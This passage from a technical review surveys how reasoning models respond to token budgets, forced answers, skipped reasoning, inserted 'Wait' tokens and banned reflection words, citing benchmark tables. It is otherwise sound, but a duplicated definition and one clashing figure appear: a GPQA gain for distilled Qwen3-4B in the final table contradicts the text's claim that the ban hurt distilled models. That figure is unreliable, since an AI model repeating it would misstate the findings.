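A weakness of the test is that its curves come from two different interventions. Wu used the published outputs of s1, in which the end-of-thinking marker closed the reasoning, but stopped the other models with a new system prompt that told them to answer without explanation. Wu left out a fifth model, the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, because it ignored that prompt and kept reasoning. Still, the argument hardly depends on these details, because it would be surprising if cutting off unfinished solutions did not lower accuracy.

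Fine-tuning still matters given Wu's result, because it explains how high the curve goes, even though truncation explains why it slopes upwards. Fine-tuning nearly doubled s1's accuracy without a cap and stretched the curve over thousands of tokens instead of hundreds. s1 exceeds its unforced accuracy only on the part of the curve with added "Waits", where the gain on AIME 2024 is two problems.

Later work relies on the truncation view to save computation. *ThinkJev* (2026) generates one trace, copies the model's state at checkpoints such as 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and adds a stopping sentence to each copy to get an answer. A capped run with the same random seed would contain exactly the same tokens up to the cap, so a single trace supplies the answer at every budget.

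### Forcing an answer from an unfinished trace

If a model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the user gets no answer. Answer forcing uses a few more tokens to get one. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba reasoning model. When a response reached the limit without an answer, they kept the reasoning, inserted the marker and an answer cue, and allowed a short continuation of 120 tokens on AIME, 16 on GPQA Diamond and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Ordinary runs had the same total allowance, and their unfinished responses scored zero.

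The table shows the share of ordinary responses that each limit cut off, followed by accuracy without and with answer forcing. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 contests.

| Limit | AIME: cut off | AIME: accuracy | GPQA: cut off | GPQA: accuracy | LiveCodeBench: cut off | LiveCodeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 100% | 0.6% → 9.4% | 95.8% | 4.0% → 60.3% | 97.1% | 5.3% → 19.8% |
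| 8k | 95.0% | 5.6% → 21.7% | 67.0% | 31.3% → 66.8% | 81.5% | 19.6% → 29.5% |
| 16k | 66.7% | 34.4% → 45.6% | 16.7% | 69.5% → 75.8% | 70.9% | 28.8% → 36.4% |
| 32k | 33.3% | 65.0% → 69.4% | 0.5% | 78.1% → 77.3% | 51.8% | 42.7% → 48.4% |
| 64k | 6.7% | no figure → 79.4% | 0% | 78.3% → 79.5% | 45.1% | 44.4% → 54.3% |

At the 4k limit, answer forcing added 8.9 points on AIME, 56.2 on GPQA Diamond and 14.5 on LiveCodeBench. Part of the difference comes from the format of the tests. GPQA questions offer four choices, so random guesses on the unfinished responses alone would have brought accuracy to about 28%. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so guessing would add almost nothing.

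Even so, 60.3% is far above 28%, and it is more than three quarters of the model's GPQA score with a token limit sixteen times as large. On AIME the corresponding share is about an eighth. The model could evidently answer many of the science questions after 4,000 tokens or fewer, while most of the contest problems needed the rest of the trace. Measuring how much the first 4,000 tokens contributed on GPQA would require a run with no reasoning.

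The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. The baseline gives no credit for unfinished responses, so answer forcing mostly repairs a failure to finish. This matters to anyone who sets an output limit, but it does not show that the model reasons better. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of model compression, uses answer forcing to separate failure to finish from poor reasoning. The uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.2% on MATH500 with a forced answer after 1,000 tokens and 90.0% after 16,000, close to its 90.2% without forcing. A heavily compressed version scored only 27.8% when left to finish by itself, but between 40.4% and 43.2% with a forced answer at any budget, so compression had damaged its ability both to finish and to solve problems.

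A cap can still hurt performance on tasks that need long reasoning. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents with unequal information deal with a bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with reasoning turned off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The capped teams ran out of time less often than those without reasoning (41 episodes against 75), but they took slightly more wrong actions (109 against 97). A little reasoning made the teams act more readily but no more accurately.

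Machine translation is at the other extreme. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) found that the translation quality of general-purpose reasoning models rose slightly between no reasoning and about 100 tokens, then stayed mostly flat up to 2,000. An operator who knows the model but not the task therefore has little basis for choosing a cap.

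### Caps during training

Developers also usually cap the length of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, because long attempts take a lot of compute. This cap can change how the model responds to later budgets. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a 4k-token cap and gave no reward to unfinished attempts. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 points at a 4k limit but trailed it by 30.2 points at 64k, where its average response had shrunk from about 27,000 tokens to 5,000. Adding "Wait" to prolong its reasoning did not restore the lost accuracy.

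To find the cause, the team fine-tuned the original model on two sets of its own correct solutions, all with at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In one set, the reasoning had ended naturally. In the other, the team had cut off longer reasoning and forced the answer. At a 64k-token limit, training on the natural endings raised AIME accuracy from 78.8% to 83.0%, while training on the forced ones lowered it to 40.4%. The harm therefore came from training on reasoning that was cut off, rather than on reasoning that was short.

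Muennighoff and colleagues had found the opposite failure. They limited their training samples to 4,096 tokens without adding an ending, which cut off 74% of them, many before the answer. The resulting model was trained on few examples of how a trace ends. On AIME 2024, its traces averaged 20,721 tokens and its accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 6,984 tokens and 50.0% for a model trained on complete samples. The probability of the end-of-thinking marker is thus learned, and training can make it too high or too low.

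### Skipping the reasoning altogether

A budget of zero is the extreme case of answer forcing. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method they called NoThinking. They filled the reasoning section with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", added the end-of-thinking marker and let the model answer. Their main model was the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

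At very small budgets, NoThinking worked better than ordinary reasoning. With about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, an easier contest than AIME, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary reasoning with a forced answer scored 28.9%. Without a cap, NoThinking used two to five times fewer tokens than ordinary reasoning. It matched ordinary reasoning on two tests of formal theorem proving, but was less accurate on the other tests when the model had only one attempt.

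The name is a little misleading, because the model still writes a worked solution in its answer. At 700 tokens, the comparison is between a compact solution and the start of a long exploration that the software interrupted, so it is not surprising that the compact solution does better there and loses its advantage at around 3,500 tokens.

NoThinking does better when the model can make several attempts. Ma and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, then

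pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. As k grew, NoThinking caught up with ordinary reasoning on every test. This is useful where software can check the answers, as in formal proofs, since many short attempts can run at the same time. Without a checker, someone still has to pick the right answer out of the k.

For a single attempt at hard problems, the loss can be severe. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, used NoThinking as a baseline for a method of suppressing words:

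| Model and test | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 20.0% |

The skipped runs were limited to 10,000 tokens and the ordinary runs to 32,768, which somewhat disadvantages QwQ-32B in the comparison. It averaged about 8,000 tokens on both contests even with its reasoning section closed, so some of its answers probably hit the limit. The limit can hardly explain the drop for Qwen3-32B, which averaged about 2,500 tokens or fewer.

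The token counts also show that closing the reasoning section does not always stop the reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained to work with and without a reasoning trace, gave short answers when the trace was empty. QwQ-32B had no such training and kept reasoning in its answer, which probably helps explain why it lost less accuracy.

*AdaptThink* (2025) reports that long reasoning brings notable benefits only on challenging problems, and that leaving the reasoning trace empty can be more accurate and more efficient on simple ones. It therefore uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason.

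An empty trace is also not always the same as a product's "thinking off" setting. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the two on questions about images and video. For the Qwen3.5 models, they produce the same prompt. But Qwen3.8-27B has an extra line that sets the reasoning effort, and Google's Gemma 4 has a flag that turns thinking on. With these left in place and the trace empty, accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and a related model, DiffusionGemma, was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with thinking off. These models seem to do badly when a prompt announces reasoning but contains none.

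### Budgets and effort levels in products

Products offer two main controls over reasoning length. An effort level is a request for more or less reasoning, and the model still ends the reasoning itself. A thinking budget is a number of tokens that the serving software enforces.

Changing the effort level can have a large effect on some tasks and almost none on others. In a table that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled, OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model, scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 83.8% at high. On translation, Li and colleagues found that the average difference between low and high effort on xAI's Grok-3-Mini was less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Effort levels also don't guarantee a particular length. OpenAI's documentation at the time said only that lower effort "can" reduce the tokens used.

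Stating a token budget in the prompt can't replace budget forcing, at least for models not trained on such instructions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and told it to take them very seriously, but the model did not keep to them. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4,000 tokens, its average response on AIME fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. The average was the same when they told it that it had 16,000.

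Enforced budgets work much like the first half of the s1 procedure. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, tracks each request's reasoning section and, once it exceeds its budget, changes the logits so that the end-of-thinking marker must come next. According to PaddlePaddle's *thinking budget* documentation, FastDeploy, a similar program, forces a line break and then the marker, and lets the caller add a stopping sentence before the limit.

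Such a sentence gives the model a reason to stop, whereas a bare marker might cut it off in the middle of a calculation. In *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing with models such as Qwen3-VL, the sentence before the marker begins "Time is up" and instructs the model to answer from the considerations it already has. Li and colleagues made the ending more gradual by raising the probability of a line break and of the marker at about 95% of the budget, and forcing both only at the end. Neither study isolates how much the softer ending helps.

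Some small models need a cap on their reasoning. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B failed to close their reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts and scored near zero without a cap. The evaluators chose a cap of 32,000 tokens, which they call arbitrary because Alibaba does not publish a recommended limit. They suspect that the smallest models in these families had too little reinforcement learning on their own attempts, since the larger ones stop much more reliably. The same kind of cap also limits how far a slowdown attack can prolong the reasoning.

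Operators need to check that the cap is working. In a post on vLLM's forum, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user describes extracting data from scanned documents with Qwen3.5-9B. On dense pages, the model reasoned in loops until it used up its output allowance, and it never produced the data. The user set a thinking budget to prevent this, but vLLM 0.18.0 accepted the setting without applying it or reporting an error.

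## When an added "Wait" improves the answer

Added "Waits" won s1-32B two more problems on AIME 2024 and won its successor none. Elsewhere, the same word has produced anything from a very large improvement to a clear loss. The outcome depends on how often the extra reasoning repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Let a be the model's accuracy before the insertion, r the share of wrong answers repaired, and b the share of right answers spoiled. Then

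change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ab

Let a be the model's accuracy before "Wait" is added, r the fraction of wrong answers that "Wait" corrects, and b the fraction of right answers that it makes wrong. At 90% accuracy, the model has nine right answers for every wrong one, so "Wait" helps only if r is more than nine times b. At 20% accuracy, r need only exceed a quarter of b. If a test starts every item from a mistake, a is zero and "Wait" cannot lower the score.

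### Planted errors

The largest gains come from a test of that last kind. A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may be unable to recognize it, or may not have checked for it. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the software writes the wrong answer into the model's own response and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model points out the error when a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, but ends its turn without correcting the error when the same sentence is in its own response.

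Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors attributed to the user but only 20% of those attributed to itself, its blind spot is 75%. The model can evidently correct most of the errors, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

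The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. For the second, Tsui had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write reasoning errors into the solutions of 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems. The third has 448 solutions to harder problems in which a language model had made a real mistake. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Average accuracy changed as follows:

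| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Same, with "However" appended | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Same, with "But" appended | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Same, with "Wait" appended | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Any of the three words keeps the model writing, which may account for much of the gain, since a model that ends its turn cannot correct anything. On the grade-school problems, however, "Wait" beats "But" by 18 points, and that difference must come from the word itself.

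With "Wait" appended, some non-reasoning models scored nearly as high as their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% with its thinking mode off, 79.3% with it off and "Wait" appended, and 89.4% with it on. The Qwen comparison is cleaner because all three conditions use the same weights.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of example answers for ordinary models, the median example contains no correcting words such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". In two collections of reasoning traces, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so ordinary models are rarely trained on text in which the writer corrects a mistake. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama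 model on 5,306 short reasoning traces. Its accuracy on the planted grade-school errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so they must have taught the model a habit of correcting itself.

"Wait" does not seem to work by making the model treat its own text as someone else's. Tsui measured the average difference in internal state between the test with the error in the model's own output and the test with the error in the user's message. Shifting the Llama model's state towards the user-message version by three times that difference raised accuracy on the grade-school errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. Appending "Wait" moved the state in that direction by less than a tenth of the difference, yet it improved correction substantially. Tsui suggests that "Wait" draws on associations from pretraining, where such words tend to precede a re-examination.

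These results measure only r. Every item begins with a mistake, so the benchmark cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Models also seem to notice planted errors more easily than their own. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

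### Finished answers to hard problems

Wu tested "Wait" on models' solutions to AIME 2024 problems, where it could correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. After each finished response, Wu added the word and sent the whole conversation back to the model, twice in a row. The figures average three runs, except for DeepSeek-V3, where Wu dropped one run because the output was nonsense.

| Model | Accuracy before | After one "Wait" | After two | Answer kept after the first | Answer kept after the second |
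|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| R1-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

R1-32B, the distilled reasoning model, changed its answer once in 90 attempts after the first "Wait" and twice after the second. Its second continuation matched the first word for word in 55.6% of cases. Some models wrote that they would re-check their work, then repeated the same solution. Wu tried to break the repetition by raising the temperature to about 2, but this lowered the accuracy of most models, and R1-32B still kept its answer 96.7% of the time.

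The other three models gained only one, two and three correct answers. DeepSeek-V3's result is the most informative because Tsui tested a version of the same model on planted errors, where "Wait" raised its accuracy by more than 33 points. On its own AIME solutions, DeepSeek-V3 gained one correct answer in 60. A likely reason for the difference is that the model could recognise the planted errors but could not solve many of the AIME problems it got wrong.

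Wu's procedure added "Wait" after the model had given a complete answer, whereas budget forcing adds it at the end of a reasoning trace that is still open. This difference may matter for R1-32B.

Adding more "Waits" can also undo a correction. Wu gives the example of a model comparing 9.11 with 9.8. Its first answer is that 9.11 is larger. After a "Wait", it lines up the decimal places, finds that 0.11 is less than 0.80 and corrects the answer. After another "Wait", it repeats the correct comparison of the decimals but then claims that 9.11 has the larger whole-number part, and returns to its first answer. In the published outputs of s1, the model solved one extra problem with one "Wait". With two, it got that problem wrong and solved a different one. The score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. Someone who does not already know the answer cannot tell where to stop.

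The formula for a single "Wait" extends to a series of them. If r and b stay the same each time, accuracy after the next "Wait" is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

If each "Wait" corrects a fraction r of wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of right ones, adding it repeatedly moves accuracy towards r / (r + b), whatever the starting value. With r at 20% and b at 5%, the limit is 80%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 65% after one "Wait" and about 69% after two, while a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one. Even at the limit, individual answers keep switching between right and wrong, as they did in s1.

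### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell as more "Waits" were added. It tested three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, repeatedly replacing the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait". On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the smallest model normally used 385 reasoning tokens and scored 82.2%. It scored 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens on average, but only 70.3% with 15,980. The other models and tests showed the same pattern. If r and b were constant, accuracy would move steadily in one direction, so they must change as the "Waits" accumulate.

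Ghosal and colleagues think the early gain is an illusion. In their account, "Wait" does not improve the reasoning but only makes the answers more varied. They illustrate this with answers that lie along a line. Suppose the model's answers follow a bell curve with variance v, the reward follows another bell curve with variance w, and the two centres are a distance d apart. The average reward is

exp(−d² / 2(v + w)) / √(2π(v + w))

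Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero shows that, as v increases, the reward rises until v + w = d² and then falls. If the model's answers are centered away from the target, a little scatter brings some of them near it and too much sends most of them past it, but the center never moves closer to the target.

For evidence, they sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and measured the entropy of those answers. On MATH500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 as the average trace grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. At 16,109 tokens, entropy was 3.0 and accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 83.2% without any added "Wait".

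The early gain on GSM8K is too large for this explanation. Suppose that "Wait" changes a share ε of the answers, regardless of whether they are right. A right answer that changes becomes wrong. Even if every wrong answer that changes becomes right, the effect on accuracy is

(1 − a)ε − aε = (1 − 2a)ε

If the model changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, its accuracy would fall whenever it started above 50%, and it started at 82.2%. To gain five points, it must have changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so the extra reasoning carried some information about which answers were wrong. The bell-curve picture doesn't show this because it follows a single question that the model gets wrong on average, whereas the model was already right on most of GSM8K.

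The entropy figures are also hard to interpret. If the correct answer has 78.3% of the probability on average, an entropy of 3.0 would require the other 21.7% to be spread evenly over more than a thousand wrong answers per question. The measure probably reflects differences in wording as well as in the answers.

Growing randomness is a better explanation for the later decline, although the model may also lose track of its reasoning when the text is forty times its usual length. Either way, one long trace is a poor use of 16,000 tokens, which are enough for about forty ordinary GSM8K traces. When Ghosal and colleagues used that budget for separate traces and took a majority vote, which discards scattered errors, the smallest model's accuracy rose 10.1 points above its ordinary level. When they used it for a single forced trace, which has to end on one answer, accuracy fell by 11.8 points.

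*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) also reports losses. It applied a form of budget forcing to distilled DeepSeek models, with up to 20 forced continuations and a final-answer cue at the end, and accuracy fell below that of ordinary sampling in almost every case. Its explanation is that these models already check their work and backtrack, so forcing them to continue makes them reconsider a stable result and explore alternatives. This would be a high b. In a worked example, however, the model reaches the right answer well within its budget and reaches it again after each of two forced restarts, which illustrates wasted tokens better than second-guessing. With as many as 20 continuations, the experiment may also have gone well past the point where "Wait" stops helping, so its result does not rule out a gain from the first one or two.

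### "Wait" after training under a token limit

Adding "Wait" seems well suited to a model that has learned to stop too early. Zavidnyi and colleagues had such a model, the version of Qwen3.5-4B that they trained with a 4k-token cap. To test whether early stopping was its only problem, they discarded its final answer and extended the same trace with up to four "Waits".

With "Wait" added at a 64k limit, the model used about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per response. Its accuracy did not change on AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench. Without the added "Waits", it trailed the original model by 30.2, 9.1 and 9.0 points on these tests, so adding them recovered none of the loss on AIME, less than a third on GPQA Diamond, and more than half on LiveCodeBench. The researchers conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning, not merely taught it to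 stop early. The AIME result supports this well, but early stopping may have been a large part of the problem on programming tasks.

The model sometimes had little left to do when it was forced to continue. In one example, it had already solved a problem about logarithms and checked the result. After another "Wait", it wrote, "Actually I already did this twice and it's correct."

At a 4k-token limit, the same intervention appears very harmful. Accuracy fell by 36.1 points on AIME, 51.0 on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on LiveCodeBench. Most of the drop on the first two tests probably comes from responses that hit the limit before finishing, which score zero. The model's ordinary AIME responses averaged about 5,000 tokens when the limit allowed it. Without the intervention, the model solved about 36% of the AIME problems within 4k tokens, so a drop of 36.1 points leaves accuracy near zero.

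The GPQA figures support the same conclusion. The model normally scored 67.2% at that limit, so the forced version scored about 16%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices. A model that confused itself but still finished its answers would be unlikely to score so far below chance, while one that often gave no answer easily could. These drops are therefore weak evidence that "Wait" turns right answers into wrong ones. They do show that an operator who adds "Waits" also has to leave room for the text that follows.

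### A trained replacement for "Wait"

Nobody designed "Wait" as a control, so a better one may exist. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) tried to train one in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of three distilled DeepSeek models and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers a model converts a token into before processing it. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait". They ran budget forcing on mathematics problems with the new token in place of "Wait", and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and the required answer format.

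Training took about five days per model on eight graphics processors. It allowed one forced continuation per problem, while the tests allowed up to three. The table gives accuracy without forcing, then with "Wait", then with the learned token. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and common-sense questions, tests whether the token works outside mathematics.

| Test | Qwen-based, 1.5 billion | Qwen-based, 7 billion | Llama-based, 8 billion |
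|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% → 80.1% → 83.7% | 88.8% → 91.7% → 94.9% | 78.4% → 84.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH500 | 79.9% → 81.2% → 82.5% | 89.4% → 92.2% → 92.9% | 79.6% → 86.0% → 90.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 45.7% → 47.6% → 47.7% | 71.1% → 73.9% → 74.8% | 79.7% → 82.0% → 83.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9% → 23.9% → 24.1% | 46.1% → 47.2% → 46.8% | 35.7% → 38.4% → 41.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 23.5% → 22.4% | 36.4% → 36.8% → 36.1% | 29.3% → 30.3% → 30.3% |

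The Llama-based model gained 15.4 points on GSM8K from one trained embedding. Nothing else changed, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems. After the new token, it often began by checking its work or trying again. In one GSM8K problem, a farmer sells 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen, and the smallest model first calculated a weekly income of $7,938. After the learned token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and got the correct answer, $294.

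Accuracy also depends on which ordinary word is added. On GSM8K, the Llama-based model scored 85.2% with "Hmm" and 84.9% with "Wait", but only 79.8% with "Alternatively". With the explicit instruction "Critique your previous step and try again", it scored 77.8%, slightly below its score without any forcing.

In the smallest model Ringel and colleagues tested, the learned token changed about 7% of all GSM8K answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. Given the model's starting accuracy, this means the token corrected roughly 32% of the wrong answers (r) and spoiled about 3% of the right ones (b). On AIME, about 9% of answers changed in each direction, leaving no net gain, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between samples. The GSM8K result is further evidence against the view that extra reasoning only makes answers more variable, and it comes from the same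 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ghosal and colleagues used to measure entropy.

Whether "Wait" raises or lowers a score can depend on how answers are graded. A common automatic checker accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box. Under that rule, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%, because the extra reasoning made the model more likely to leave out the box. When another language model judged the answers that the checker could not read, "Wait" raised the score from 78.1% to 80.1%. The strict rule favored the learned token, whose training rewarded the boxed format. That token appeared to add 14.9 points under the strict rule but only 5.6 under the fairer one. Differences in grading could explain some of the disagreement between experiments on "Wait".

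Reinforcement learning can also incorporate the half of budget forcing that shortens reasoning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8k-token cap, it gained 41.3 points on AIME at an 8k limit and lost 22.3 at 64k, much as it had with the 4k cap. When they repeated the training with answer forcing, which let even unfinished attempts earn a reward, the loss at 64k shrank to 1.6 points, but the gain at 8k became a loss of 2.2 points. With less pressure to finish early, the model kept its ability to use a large budget but did not learn to work within a small one.

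### Where checking is already a habit

Most of these results would make sense if "Wait" helped models that can spot an error but have not learned to start checking, and added little to models that already check. Tsui's ordinary models fit the first description, and R1-32B on AIME fits the second. The three models that Ringel and colleagues used are harder to explain this way. They are distilled reasoning models that learned from traces full of "Waits", yet adding another one improved all three on GSM8K and MATH500.

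The hypothesis can still hold if the habit of self-checking depends on the task. Tsui tested the same Llama-based model and found a blind spot of 49% on trivial questions, 13.4% on grade-school problems and 0.5% on real model errors. Apparently the model checks its own text in long mathematical solutions but often leaves a one-line mistake uncorrected. The smallest distilled model also seems to check less on easy problems, since its traces averaged 385 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 2,657 on MATH500.

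Whether an added "Wait" helps depends more on the state of the particular trace than on the type of model. It is most likely to help when the answer is wrong and the model could find the mistake but has not yet looked for it. Easy questions that a model answered too quickly often meet these conditions. On competition problems, a reasoning model has usually already checked its answer, or it cannot find the mistake however often it looks.

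Some of the evidence does not fit this version of the hypothesis well. The Llama-based model gained as much from "Wait" on MATH500 as on GSM8K, although it should check its work more on MATH500, the harder test. Kang and colleagues counted reflections and found that reasoning models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. The small gains on AIME may also be due to a token cap. Ringel and colleagues limited the reasoning to 9,216 tokens, and AIME traces are long. If a trace reaches the cap before the model tries to stop, the software never inserts "Wait".

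A direct test would sort traces by whether the model had already rechecked its answer, insert "Wait" into both groups, and count separately the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it spoils. An operator can run a simpler test by comparing answers before and after a single "Wait" on a sample of questions with known answers. If "Wait" corrects no more answers than it spoils, it does not justify the extra tokens on that kind of question. A trained token is unlikely to help in that case either, since Ringel and colleagues found no significant benefit from theirs where "Wait" had failed to help.

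## Suppressing "Wait" and similar words

Most late rechecks leave the answer unchanged, so an operator might save tokens by stopping the model from writing the words that introduce them. Wang and colleagues tested this with NoWait, which bans such words during generation. The method requires access to the logits but no training.

### Banning a class of words

NoWait has three steps:

1. The team ran QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 32 times, split the traces at blank lines and collected the most frequent reflection words.
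2. For each model they wanted to test, they searched the vocabulary for every token that contains one of these words, including variants such as "WAIT". They removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".
3. While the model was writing, they set the logits of all these tokens to a large negative value, which makes their probability practically zero.

The paper reports 15 words but lists 17. Some, such as "hmm", "wait" and "double-check", usually signal a pause or a recheck. Others, including "but", "now", "other" and "any", have everyday uses unrelated to reflection. The results therefore apply to the words as a group and cannot show the effect of "Wait" alone.

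Such a ban has the most effect where the banned tokens were most likely. If they have a combined probability q at some position, the softmax formula implies that the ban divides the probability of every other token by 1 − q. At q = 5%, this changes almost nothing, but at q = 88%, every other token becomes about eight times as likely, and the model has to write something that was improbable before the ban. The end-of-thinking marker is not on the list, so its probability rises too. If "Wait" has a probability of 60% at the end of a paragraph and the marker has 10%, banning "Wait" raises the marker to 25%.

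### Savings on text and losses on images

Wang and colleagues ran each test five times with a limit of 32,768 tokens and counted unfinished traces as wrong. The table shows accuracy without and with the ban, then the change in tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a Microsoft model. AMC 2023 has 40 problems.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
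| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

On AIME, the changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2025, for example, is two more correct answers out of 150. The token savings are much more consistent.

The ban lowered accuracy more on GPQA Diamond, the only text test outside mathematics. Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1%, a loss of about 12 of 198 questions, and used 15% fewer tokens. That loss is larger than any in the table, though Wang and colleagues describe the GPQA losses as slight.

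In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues report best-case savings of "up to 27%–51%". In the nine text results above, the savings range from 13% to 31% and average 22%. The 51% comes from an image test with Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small model from Moonshot AI.

Kimi-VL also lost accuracy on all four image tests. The losses were 1.8 to 2.5 points on three of them. On the fourth, EMMA-mini, which requires combined reasoning about text and images, the ban removed 60% of the tokens and accuracy fell 7.25 points, from 34.75% to 27.50%, so the model lost about a fifth of its correct answers. QvQ-72B-Preview, an Alibaba model, lost between 0.1 and 4.0 points on the same four tests. Its accuracy also fell 1.9 points on one video test and did not change on another. Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons on images and video, although the abstract says the method does not compromise the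 models' usefulness.

One of the team's examples suggests how this can happen. QvQ watches a video and has to say how a pendulum's energy changes when someone adds an item to the experiment. It normally uses 2,119 tokens to work through the conservation of energy and the five options. With the ban, it uses 445 tokens, and it chooses the correct option both times. The short trace only describes the video and states an answer without arguing for it, though Wang and colleagues see it as more direct reasoning.

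### Do distilled models depend more on the words?

Wang and colleagues found that on hard problems, the ban hurt distilled models much more than Qwen3-32B, which they treated as a model trained with reinforcement learning. They compared it with smaller, distilled Qwen3 models and also tested two other distilled models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 69.2% → 63.1% |
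| Qwen3-14B, distilled | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | 59.6% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | 57.1% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | 53.5% → 76.3% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B, distilled | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% | 54.1% → 42.8% |
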